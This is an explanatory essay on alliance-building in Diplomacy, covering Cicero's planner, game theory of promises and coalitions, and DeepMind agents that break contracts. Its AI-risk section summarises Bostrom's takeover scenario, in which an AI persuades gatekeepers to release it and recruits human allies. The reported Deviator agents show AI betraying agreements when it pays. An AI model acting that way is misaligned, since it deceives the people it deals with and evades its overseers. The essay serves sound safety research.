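# Planning and persuasion in alliance-building by AI agents: Cicero and later negotiation tests

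## Alliances in Diplomacy and the two abilities they call on

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. The players compete for 34 scoring regions, called supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins. After the players draw their countries, luck plays no part, and much depends on what they promise each other in private and whether they keep those promises.

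Diplomacy has become a test for artificial intelligence because it combines calculation with talk. Unlike a chess program, which gains nothing by talking to its opponent, a Diplomacy program will usually lose if it cannot win anyone's help. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an AI agent from Meta. Cicero combines a planner, which predicts the other players' orders and chooses its own, with a language module, which writes its messages. It played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know it was a program, and its average score was more than double theirs.

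An alliance seems to take two abilities: working out which partnership would be beneficial, and getting the partner to join and stay. Cicero's makers put these in separate parts of the system, but the abilities may not be as clearly separate as that design suggests.

### One turn of the game

Each year of play has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and both begin with negotiation. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) allows 30 minutes for negotiation before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Players meet in twos and threes to bargain, threaten and spread rumours, and they may even sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. They then write orders for their units in secret and reveal them simultaneously, so a player who relies on a promise has to act before seeing whether the other side has kept it.

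The units are armies and fleets. Each has a strength of one, and a province can hold only one unit. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same province, both stay where they started. An attack on a unit that holds its ground also fails unless the attacker is stronger. Players call such a deadlock a standoff, and one unit attacking another always ends that way because all units are equally strong.

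The support order offers a way out. A unit gives up its own move for the turn to add its strength to another unit's, provided that it could itself have moved into the province in question. The supported unit may belong to another player, and Bakhtin and colleagues observe that much of the negotiation in Diplomacy is about such support.

A player can also support one of his units with another, but he has few to spare. Russia starts with four of the 22 units on the board, and every other player starts with three. Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* (2023) state that no player begins with the means to eliminate another. Early gains compound because after each Fall turn a player's number of units adjusts to the number of supply centres he controls. Twelve centres start out neutral, and the players usually take these within a few moves. After that, a player can gain a centre only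 by taking it from another player.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's design with a message from Austria to Italy (players go by the names of their countries). Austria suggests working together and asks for support into Bohemia so that both can grow quickly. Austria has an army in Vienna and Italy has one in Tyrolia, and both provinces border Bohemia. Suppose that a German army is holding Bohemia.

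| What happens besides Austria's attack from Vienna | Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy does nothing | 1 | 1 | Standoff |
| Italy supports the attack | 2 | 1 | Austria takes Bohemia; the German army must retreat or disband |
| Italy supports the attack, and a second German army, in Munich, supports the defence | 2 | 2 | Standoff |
| Italy supports the attack, and the German army in Munich attacks Tyrolia | 1 | 1 | Standoff, because an attack on a supporting unit cancels its support |

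Austria can enter Bohemia only with Italy's help, and the attack can still fail when Italy keeps its word, as in the last two rows. The two must also agree on the exact orders, because a support order has to match the move it supports. If Austria changes its mind and sends the Vienna army to Galicia, Italy has wasted a turn.

Italy also has a reason to betray Austria, because Tyrolia borders Trieste, an Austrian supply centre. If Austria has left Trieste empty, Italy can promise its support but move into Trieste instead, and it will own the centre if this is a Fall turn. Austria finds out when the players read their orders aloud.

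### From finding a partner to leaving one

Before Italy writes that support order, Austria has to find a partner whose interests fit its own, choose a plan for the two of them, propose it, get Italy to believe it, and judge Italy's reply. Afterwards, Austria has to decide each turn whether to stay in the alliance. Only two of these six steps rely more or less entirely on either planning or social skill.

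Choosing the joint plan is the step closest to pure planning. Someone who had never met the Italian player could work out from the map which pair of orders takes Bohemia and what each side leaves exposed by trying. Proposing the plan is the most clearly social step, because a player can present the same pair of orders as a request, an offer or a threat, and the wording and timing may decide whether the other player agrees.

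Even the joint plan has a social side, though, because part of what looks like social skill evidently lies in the choice of moves. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier program that learned by playing against itself. It was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly against several humans at once, because its style of play did not fit the norms and expectations of potential human allies. Phrasing could not have been the cause, since this was no-press Diplomacy, the variant in which players cannot exchange messages.

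The other four steps are harder to divide between planning and persuasion. Finding a partner is partly a matter of reading the map, which shows Austria who its neighbours are and which of them has something to gain in Bohemia. But Austria has to talk to other players to learn whether Italy bears a grudge from three turns ago, would be happy with a draw, or made Germany a conflicting promise ten minutes earlier.

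Getting another player to believe a promise is partly a social task, and a good reputation helps. Renegade Game Studios warns new players that habitual liars end up without willing allies. But Italy can also check Austria's promise against the board. If Austria would be better off keeping the promise than breaking it, Italy needs little persuading, so a planner that finds deals both sides want to keep removes much of the need for persuasion. Austria faces the same problem when Italy replies that it would be delighted, because it has to weigh both how the reply sounds and what Trieste is worth to Italy.

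Players must also decide when to leave an alliance. Wizards of the Coast tells them that they need help from others to survive but must eventually stand alone to win. To choose when to turn on an ally, a player must partly calculate whether the centres gained now are worth the help lost later. But the amount of help lost depends on how the victim and the other players react, so a player who explains the betrayal well may lose less than that calculation suggests.

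### Lies, broken commitments and deception

Players use these words loosely, but they mean different things. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the hearer to believe. In one of the worked examples in the Wizards of the Coast rulebook, Russia lies to Germany, saying its army will leave Prussia, and then orders the army to hold. Because the Russian army stays, the German army ordered from Berlin to Prussia cannot move, and neither can the fleet ordered from Kiel to Berlin behind it.

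A broken commitment is a stated action that the speaker does not carry out, whether or not he intended to. Russia's message was a lie and also became a broken commitment. A player can also break a commitment without lying, if he promises support in good faith and changes his plans after the next conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues had to allow for both cases when they matched the messages in old human games to the orders that followed.

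Deception means causing a false belief in order to gain an advantage, and it does not require a lie. Austria might tell Italy the truth about Bohemia so that Italy assumes it has heard the whole plan and leaves Venice open to an Austrian fleet. A lie that Italy does not believe is not deception. People disagree about whether deception also requires an intention to deceive. This disagreement matters more when the speaker is a program, because it is unclear what would count as a program's intention.

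Anyone who has the messages and the orders can count broken commitments. Calling one a lie also requires knowing what the speaker was planning when sending the message, and calling it deception requires knowing that the hearer believed the message.

### Why the division matters for AI risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six tasks that a very advanced AI might excel at and that would matter if it tried to take power. He called excellence at any of them a "superpower". Two are strategizing and social manipulation; the others are intelligence amplification, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

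Bostrom uses "strategizing" to cover planning, forecasting, setting priorities and analysing how best to reach a distant goal. A system with this ability could achieve long-term aims and overcome intelligent opposition. He uses "social manipulation" to cover modelling people and their psychology, manipulating them, and persuading them through rhetoric. He says an AI could use these skills to recruit human support, talk its gatekeepers into releasing it from confinement, and persuade states and organisations to take some course of action.

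Recruiting human allies is in the social row, but it also takes strategizing, because somebody has to decide which people to approach, what to ask of them and which of them will back out. Bostrom's takeover scenario draws on both rows. The AI works out a robust long-term plan, and it may then persuade people to give it internet access or to act for it in the physical world. The rows also overlap. Forecasting is in the strategizing row and psychological modelling is in the social row, but predicting whether Italy will keep its word surely takes both. Bostrom does not claim that the six abilities are independent. He leaves open whether a system could have some of them and lack the others for long, and he expects that a system with one could use it to acquire more.

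His standard is also far higher than any board game can test. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, says an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Diplomacy bears on the more modest question of whether an agent that is good at one of these two abilities can build alliances without being good at the other.

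Safety testers should worry about different systems depending on whether alliances require planning, social skill or both. If planning is enough, an AI that writes clumsily could still gather human allies, and a test that measured only its persuasiveness would miss the danger. If social skill is enough, a fluent system with poor foresight is already a concern. If alliances need both, keeping either ability weak offers some protection, but only as long as the system cannot acquire the missing one. Bostrom's argument gives little reassurance that it can't.

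### Three hypotheses

The obvious experiment is to weaken one ability in an agent that builds alliances well, leave the other alone, and see what happens. Researchers call this an ablation. Each of the three hypotheses to be tested implies a different result.

| Alliance-building is... | If planning is removed | If social skill is removed |
|---|---|---|
| mainly planning | Alliances fail | Little changes, because a good offer succeeds in plain words |
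| mainly social skill | Little changes, because partners join and stay even when the plan is mediocre | Alliances fail |
| a product of the two | Alliances fail, because the agent recruits partners for plans that do not pay | Alliances fail, because good plans find no partners |

The word "product" is meant literally. Give each ability a score between 0 and 1, and let success be one multiplied by the other. An agent with 0.8 for both then succeeds at a rate of 0.64. Reduce either ability to 0.2 and the rate drops to 0.16; reduce both and it drops to 0.04. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

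A loss in both cases is not enough to show that the two abilities multiply, because the average of the two scores would also fall, from 0.8 to 0.5. The product differs from the average in how much one ability adds when the other is weak. Under the average, raising social skill from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.3 however good the planning is. Under the product, it adds 0.48 for a strong planner (0.8) but 0.12 for a weak one (0.2). To detect this difference, an experiment needs the full agent, the two ablations and a fourth version with both abilities weakened.

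The steps also overlap, because predicting what other people will do is part of both choosing a plan and persuading someone to join it. If a single ability does both jobs, an experiment that damages it will hurt planning and persuasion together, and the result will look like the product of two abilities even though only one was involved.

The final score in Diplomacy is a poor measure of success in alliances, because a player who plans badly also misplaces units and would lose ground even if every ally stayed loyal. A better measure is how often, and for how long, other players support that player.

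Ablations rarely remove an ability completely. A language model trained on human players' messages has probably learned some of their planning as well as their phrasing. A player who cannot send messages can still pull an army back from a shared border and hope that the neighbour understands. If performance barely drops, the ability may matter little, or the experiment may have left most of it in place.

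## What game theory says about promises and coalitions

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The game Diplomacy is far too large to solve this way. But a few games small enough to work out by hand show when a perfect planner would still need to persuade others, and when even a perfect talker would fail because others had no reason to believe what they heard.

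### Which pair forms?

Suppose three perfectly calculating players, Austria, Italy and Turkey, have a prize worth 1 to divide. Any two of them can decide the split, and they may give the third nothing.

Austria and Italy agree to take half each. Turkey, which has nothing, offers Italy 0.6 and keeps 0.4, so both gain by dropping Austria. Austria then offers Turkey 0.5, which is more than 0.4. Italy now has nothing and can start the bidding again.

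No division stops this. A division is safe only if every pair already receives at least 1 between them, since any pair could walk off and take 1 by itself. Call the shares a, i and t:

a + i ≥ 1
i + t ≥ 1
a + t ≥ 1

Each share appears twice, so adding the three lines gives 2(a + i + t) ≥ 3. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but the whole prize is only 1. An equal three-way split doesn't help, because any two of them then hold 2/3 together and could have 1. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on the "core", and the core of this game is empty. Narahari (2012), in *The Core*, a set of lecture notes, works the same example with a prize of 300 and finds that a division no group could improve on would require at least 450.

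An alliance can last even when the core is empty. Following the game theorist Roger Myerson, Narahari points out that players may turn down a better offer, either because a binding agreement holds them or because they fear what would happen next. When Turkey offers 0.6, an Italy that plans well can foresee that Austria will then bid for Turkey, and it may prefer to keep its half. The same reasoning would also hold Austria and Turkey together, or Italy and Turkey, so it explains why some pair might survive but not which one.

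People seem to settle on a coalition size and on how to divide the payoff even when the core is empty. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2025), people played a symmetric three-person game with an empty core, and over 86% of the coalitions that formed were pairs. Equal splits were the most common division and became more common with experience. In *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015), groups of three bargained freely in real time under majority rule, and the most frequent agreement was again an equal split between two. With three interchangeable players, though, the size and the division don't determine who gets left out.

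The Diplomacy board is less symmetric than this, and the map rules out many partners. But when two or three partnerships look about equally good, the value of each depends on what the other players agree among themselves, and the first acceptable offer may decide which partnership forms.

### When is a promise worth believing?

In this example, Austria has picked Italy as an ally, and the two have exchanged promises. Each can now keep its promise or betray the other. Austria's payoff comes first in each cell.

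| | Italy keeps | Italy betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Austria keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Austria betrays | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Italy keeps its promise, Austria gets 4 by betraying and 3 by keeping its own. If Italy betrays, Austria gets 1 by betraying and 0 by keeping its promise. Austria does better by betraying in both cases, and Italy is in the same position, so they finish with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not help, because nothing either side says changes the payoffs. Even if Austria believed everything Italy said, it would do best to betray Italy. Italy might get 4 by deceiving a partner that keeps its word against its own interest, but the two would not have much of an alliance.

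Now change the payoffs so that betraying a loyal partner no longer pays.

| | Italy keeps | Italy betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Austria keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Austria betrays | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each side wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer the outcome in which they keep their promises. This kind of game is called a "stag hunt", after two hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits alone. Austria only needs to be confident enough in Italy. If Austria thinks Italy will keep its promise with probability p, then keeping its own promise is worth 4p and betraying Italy is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Austria therefore does better by keeping its promise if p is above 2/3. A message that raised Austria's estimate of p from 1/2 to 3/4 would create a new alliance, so persuasion seems well suited to this game.

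The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this in 1990. Suppose that Italy distrusts Austria and has decided to betray it. Italy will get 3 if Austria keeps its promise and 2 if Austria doesn't, so Italy still wants Austria to keep its promise and will promise its own loyalty, just as an honest Italy would. Austria learns nothing from Italy's promise, because Italy would make it either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

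*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a stated plan is credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Italy's promise fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt it passes only the first, which is Aumann's point. Farrell and Rabin find his argument persuasive but suspect that talk would still help the hunters cooperate a good deal. Aumann's objection seems strongest if Italy decides what to do before it speaks. If Italy planned to betray Austria only because it doubted Austria, it has less reason to do so after Austria agrees to the plan.

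Experiments give some support to both sides. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, found that pairs who could not communicate tended towards the worse outcome, and that communication moved them towards the better one. But its effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile under the condition Aumann identified, where each player had a stake in the other's choice regardless of his own plans.

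### How much can cheap talk convey?

Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because the speaker loses nothing by sending them, they bind nobody, and the listener cannot verify them. They can still be useful when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, because the speaker then has no reason to lie and the listener can believe them. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled cases where the two sides' interests only partly align. Farrell and Rabin explain the model with a job applicant who would like to seem slightly more able than she is.

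The same thing can happen in Diplomacy. Say that Italy has spoken privately to Russia and knows how likely Russia is to attack Austria. As far as Austria knows, the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, all values equally likely. Italy wants Austria to defend itself, because it doesn't want Russian armies next door. But it would like Austria to be a little too worried, by 10 percentage points, so that Austria keeps its units away from the Italian border. (The numbers are invented.)

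If Italy gave an exact figure for the risk, it would add 10 points. Austria would expect this and subtract 10, so Italy would add 20, and no exact figure could stay believable. Italy could stay believable by using two vague messages, "probably safe" when the risk is below 30% and "watch out" when it is above. Austria would then take the first to mean an average risk of 15% and the second to mean 65%.

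- At a true risk of 25%, Italy wants Austria to believe 35%. The belief of 15% is 20 points off and the belief of 65% is 30 points off, so Italy says "probably safe", which is true.
- At a true risk of 35%, Italy wants Austria to believe 45%. Now 65% is the closer of the two, so Italy says "watch out", which is also true.

Italy is no longer tempted to exaggerate, because the only exaggeration available is too big. The more Italy wanted to add, the lower the dividing line would have to be. If it wanted to add 25 points, the line would be at zero and Austria could learn nothing. A message can therefore persuade a listener only as far as the speaker's interests make it believable, and better phrasing does not change this if the listener understands those interests.

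Farrell and Rabin note that it is always consistent with rational play for a listener to treat every message as noise, in which case the speaker might as well send noise. They think this is a silly prediction for people who share a language, because people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In Diplomacy, players can infer much of the speaker's motive from the positions on the board.

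Credible messages can also conflict. If Austria proposes that it should take Bohemia with Italian support, and Italy proposes the reverse, each may sincerely intend to carry out its own plan, yet the two may still reach no agreement. Farrell and Rabin note that such disputes can eliminate much of the potential gain from coordinating.

### What changes when the players meet again?

Austria and Italy now play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each keeps its promises until the other betrays it, then betrays the other in every later round. A player values a point in the next round at δ points now, and a point in the round after that at δ². δ can also be read as the chance that there will be a next round.

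An Austria that always keeps faith gets 3 every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ)

An Austria that betrays now gets 4 once and 1 in every later round:

4 + δ + δ² + ... = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping faith is at least as good as betrayal when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. Betrayal gains 1 point in the current round and loses 2 points in every round after that, so it doesn't benefit a player who gives the next round at least a third of the weight of this one.

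The threshold rises with the gain from betrayal. If Trieste and Vienna both stand empty and betrayal would bring in 9 instead of 4, then δ must be at least 3/4. The betrayed player must also be able to punish, and a neighbour with one army left can't do much about a broken promise. If everybody knows which round is the last, each player does better by betraying in that round. Keeping a promise in the round before then can't secure later cooperation, so players betray there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Diplomacy has no such fixed ending, but players can usually tell when the end is near.

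Repetition doesn't remove the need for trust, either. Take δ = 1/2 and compare a player who keeps faith and punishes betrayal with one who always betrays. Here are the totals over the whole game:

| | Italy keeps and punishes | Italy always betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Austria keeps and punishes | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Austria always betrays | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt again. If Italy plans to betray Austria, it gets 5 when Austria trusts it and 2 when Austria is suspicious, so it will still promise loyalty, and Aumann's objection applies again. Farrell and Rabin make the same argument about two firms that agree to restrict their output. They observe that an invitation to cooperate would become believable if punishment left the betrayer sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

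### Agents that punish broken contracts

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), a team mostly at DeepMind, tested several of these ideas in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. They began with agents that played no-press Diplomacy. Each agent had one network that suggested orders and another, the value function, that estimated every player's chance of winning. Both networks had learned from human games and then through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The researchers froze both networks and let the agents make contracts about the coming turn.

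The researchers tested two kinds of contract. In the first, two agents could agree on peace, meaning neither would enter the other's provinces or supply centres or help anyone else do so. In the second, each agent offered every other player a contract listing all the orders both sides would give. Each agent then chose one contract from those it had offered or received, and a contract took effect only if both sides chose it.

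To rate these detailed contracts, the agents simulated the next turn under each and applied the Nash bargaining solution, which favors the contract with the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A contract that adds 6 percentage points to Austria's chance of winning and 1 to Italy's scores 6, while one that adds 3 to each scores 9. Each side's fallback without a deal depends on the other partners available, so the agents also simulated the bargains that other pairs might strike and updated everyone's fallback. Kramár and colleagues had to damp these updates to keep the choice of partner from oscillating in a way that looks a lot like the endless outbidding in the majority game.

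The researchers then had two kinds of agent at a time play each other in every split from one against six to six against one, with 10,000 games for each main comparison.

| Agent | What it does about contracts | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every contract and assumes that others will | Won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with detailed contracts, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts |
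| Simple Deviator | Agrees, then chooses its orders as if it had not | Clearly beat Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Agrees, assumes that its partner will comply, and breaks the contract whenever that pays | Won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps contracts, but makes no more deals with a player who has broken one with it | Beat Conditional Deviators or greatly reduced their advantage |
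| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps contracts, but turns on a player who has broken one with it | Beat Conditional Deviators when Sanctioning Agents were the majority |

The agents in the first row could not flatter, explain or reassure, yet negotiating with a menu of exact orders more than doubled their rate of wins over silent agents with the same networks. They had two advantages that human players lack. Their contracts were binding in that comparison, and all the agents judged positions with the same networks, so each had an unusually good idea of what its partner would accept.

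The Deviators also faced easy opponents, since a Baseline Negotiator cannot doubt a promise. Sanctioning Agents took that advantage away. Once a player broke an agreement, they chose orders for the rest of the game to maximise their own chance of winning minus the offender's. This punishment, which gives the two chances equal weight, is harsher than refusing to deal, and it worked better.

Finally, Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator that kept its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and its partners' capacity to retaliate was small enough. They tuned these two thresholds over more than 40,000 games per setting, each with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version honoured 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its detailed ones. It broke contracts late, on average at turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts and turn 93 of 110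 with detailed ones. This fits the repeated-game calculation, in which betrayal becomes attractive when the immediate gain is large and little of the game remains. The Learned Deviator won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it was already well placed when it did so, so this doesn't show how much the betrayal contributed. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with detailed ones.

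The result depends on a credible threat, which the researchers guaranteed by programming the Sanctioning Agents to punish. Real allies have no such guarantee. Punishing puts the punisher at a disadvantage when many players break their contracts, so an agent free to learn might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to stable. They suggest that reputations, or several games against the same opponents, might help. Cicero had no model of how its messages would affect a relationship over later turns.

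### What the payoffs leave out

When calculation doesn't single out one partnership or plan, players may still converge on an obvious one. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. In his best-known example, people who have agreed to meet in New York without naming a place go to Grand Central Station. An equal split may also be a focal point. *An experimental Nash program* (2025), a study of coalition bargaining, found that people divided the proceeds equally more often when they could chat freely. Farrell and Rabin think economists overstate the importance of focal points, since people who can talk can usually name a better plan than the obvious one. In Diplomacy, where players can talk, this is probably true of choosing orders but less clearly true of choosing a partner.

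Liking can decide whom a player chooses as a coalition partner. Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, grouped people by their taste in paintings, then had them divide money in threes by majority vote. When two players came from one group and one from the other, the odd one out earned significantly less, largely because the other two more often split the money between themselves, though the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer each other. Strength can also count against a player. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, found that strong bargainers demanded larger shares, and that weak ones expected this and turned to each other from the outset. Later coalition tests on language models can show whether the models behave similarly.

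Feelings about betrayal can change which game people are playing. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that people in a prisoner's dilemma with moderate stakes behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other side does. Suppose a player who cheats a loyal partner loses 1.5 points to guilt. The 4 in the first table then becomes 2.5, less than the 3 for keeping faith, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A speaker who can make betrayal feel shameful can therefore change the payoffs, which talk in these models cannot do.

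People also reason less far than the theory assumes. In *Humans and the core partition*, Collins and Etemadidavan (2022) had people play a game about matching left and right gloves. Stable coalitions existed, but players reached them in only about 42% of games. People also often don't know what others would accept. In the experiment behind *How do coalitions get built*, one player assembled a coalition in two stages and often stopped at two members when a larger group would have produced more. The researchers suspected that these players were unsure what offers the others would accept. Efficient coalitions became more common when players could talk beforehand without making binding commitments.

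## How Cicero's planner uses conversation to predict and choose moves

People don't calculate the way game theory assumes, so a Diplomacy program based on that assumption will mispredict other players' moves. Cicero's planner uses the board and the other six players' messages to predict what they will do, then looks for orders that do well against those predictions. It repeats this process whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero submits the orders from the last run.

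### Why self-play fails with people

Chess and Go programs became superhuman through self-play, playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when players need each other's help, because there are many ways to cooperate and most work only if both partners use the same one. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human drivers' convention even if it learned a different one through self-play.

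Support orders create many such conventions in Diplomacy. Austria and Italy can take Bohemia from a German army if one attacks and the other supports, and either country can play either role. If both players have learned to be the attacker, both attacks fail, even though each player followed a good plan.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured the problem in DORA, which had taught itself without any human games. They tested it in seven-player no-press games, with one agent of one kind playing against six of another. If both kinds were equally strong, the lone agent would average a score of 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the comparison agents, had learned from human games and searched one turn ahead.

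| The odd one out | Its six opponents | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows show two DORAs trained by the same method from different random starting points. Each did badly as a guest among copies of the other. Weak play can't explain both results, so the two runs had apparently settled on incompatible conventions.

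DORA also played against people in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. DORA scored an average of 13% over its 50 games. Diplodocus-High, which also learned through self-play but was penalized for straying from human play, averaged 27%. The standard errors were 3 and 4 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

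Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of these games without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA misjudged what humans were likely to do and made no allowance for vindictiveness. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it. DORA was trained only against copies of itself, so its training included no opponents who hold grudges the way people do.

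Human games seem to help an agent much more when they influence it throughout training than when they only provide a starting point. Against a varied group of other programs, an agent that began from human play and was then free to drift from it scored 15%. DORA scored 13%, and Diplodocus-High, which kept the human influence throughout training, scored 28%.

### Starting from what people usually do

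Conversation influences Cicero's predictions through a language model called the anchor policy. Given the board, recent orders and conversation, it assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. The researchers trained it on online games between people, about 40,000 of which included messages. Its input is limited to what a player in Cicero's seat would see, so it can use Cicero's conversation with Germany but not Germany's with France. If Italy has just promised Austria support into Bohemia, the anchor policy gives that support order a higher probability, because people who wrote similar messages often gave the matching order.

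The planner's anchor policy takes the conversation as input. The researchers built it from a model already trained to predict Diplomacy messages, because this gave it a better start in interpreting what players wrote.

But a model that only imitates people is easy to fool. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), the Cicero paper, gives an example in which England has an army ready to cross the sea. The imitation model predicts with about 94% probability that England will take the army to Norway, the natural continuation of its opening. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England never agreed to this, but the model now gives Belgium a probability of 85%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to treat such thanks as a sign that the move is coming because human players usually send them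 only after a real agreement.

Cicero's planner therefore starts from the anchor policy and adds calculation. It first makes a shortlist, because a player can often choose among more than 10²⁰ sets of orders in one turn. For each player, the planner draws 30 sets from the anchor policy. It also draws up to 1,024 from a faster network, which was trained through self-play and doesn't take messages as input, and keeps the 30 that this network rates most likely. Of these 60 sets, the planner keeps the 35 that the anchor policy rates most likely.

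The faster network can propose strong moves that people tend to overlook, but the anchor policy makes the final selection of moves for the planner to evaluate. The conversation affects that selection, so the planner may never evaluate a very strong set of orders if a human seems too unlikely to choose it given what was said.

### Weighing habit against advantage

The planner's predictions come from piKL, an algorithm that Jacob and colleagues introduced. piKL assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as the anchor policy predicts. A player who gives probability π(a) to each option a, when the anchor policy gives it τ(a), is assumed to maximise:

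expected value − λ × Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the player chooses each move with exactly the probability the anchor policy predicts. The number λ sets how much weight the divergence has relative to the score.

Suppose that each option's value is fixed. Adding a little probability to option a then changes the total at a rate of value(a) − λ(log[π(a)/τ(a)] + 1). At the best mixture this rate has to be the same for every option, since the player could otherwise gain by moving probability from one to another. Rearranging gives the rule:

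policy(a) ∝ anchor(a) × exp(value(a)/λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step scales the results to add up to 1. Each time an option's value rises by λ, its odds multiply by about 2.7. Values are expected final scores, on a scale where a solo win is worth 1 and the average player gets 0.143.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Cicero is playing Austria and has had a friendly talk with Italy about leaving each other alone. The anchor policy gives 0.8 to Italy keeping the deal and 0.2 to Italy attacking. Keeping the deal is worth 0.15 to Italy and attacking is worth 0.18. With λ = 0.3:

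keep: 0.8 × exp(0.15/0.3) = 1.32
attack: 0.2 × exp(0.18/0.3) = 0.36

The predicted chance of an attack is 0.36/(1.32 + 0.36), or about 22%, only slightly higher than under the anchor policy, so Italy behaves much as people usually do after a friendly talk. With λ = 0.01, the extra 0.03 multiplies the anchor policy's odds of an attack by exp(3), or about 20, which raises the chance to 83%. Italy then usually chooses the move with the higher expected value.

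Cicero can't know which Italy it faces, so it uses a version of piKL that mixes several values of λ. The Diplodocus team, which developed this version, suggests thinking of each value as a type of player. Cicero uses six, from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the one before and all equally likely. (The planner also raises λ when a position's value is very uncertain, and multiplies it by ten on the first turn so that its predictions cover the variety of human openings. The illustration ignores both adjustments.)

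The next table adds two cases to the example. In one, the talk is hostile, and the anchor policy gives peace a probability of 0.2 and attack 0.8. In the other, shown in the last column, the talk is friendly but attacking is worth only 0.12 to Italy.

| Predicted chance that Italy attacks | Friendly talk, attack pays | Hostile talk, attack pays | Friendly talk, attack doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
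| λ = 0.3 | 22% | 82% | 18% |
| λ = 0.01 | 83% | 99% | 1% |
| Average over Cicero's six values | 62% | 93% | 7% |

Friendly words reduce the predicted chance of an attack from 93% to 62%, which still leaves Austria with good reason to guard its border. The same words are far more reassuring when Italy would lose by attacking. This is close to Farrell and Rabin's test of whether a promise is self-committing. Cicero's planner applies it by estimating how likely each move is after such a conversation and what the player would gain by making it, without a separate lie detector to label messages as honest or deceptive.

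The same calculation protects Cicero from Russia's false thanks. The anchor policy may assign a high probability to sending the army to Belgium, but if the move is bad for England, its low value reduces that probability.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Cicero, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that Cicero's fleet also backs off, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat. It withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, keeps its armies where they are and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England accepts on condition that Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland, which would expose both, Cicero accepts only the useful part of the offer, withdrawing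 the fleet but keeping the armies at the coast.

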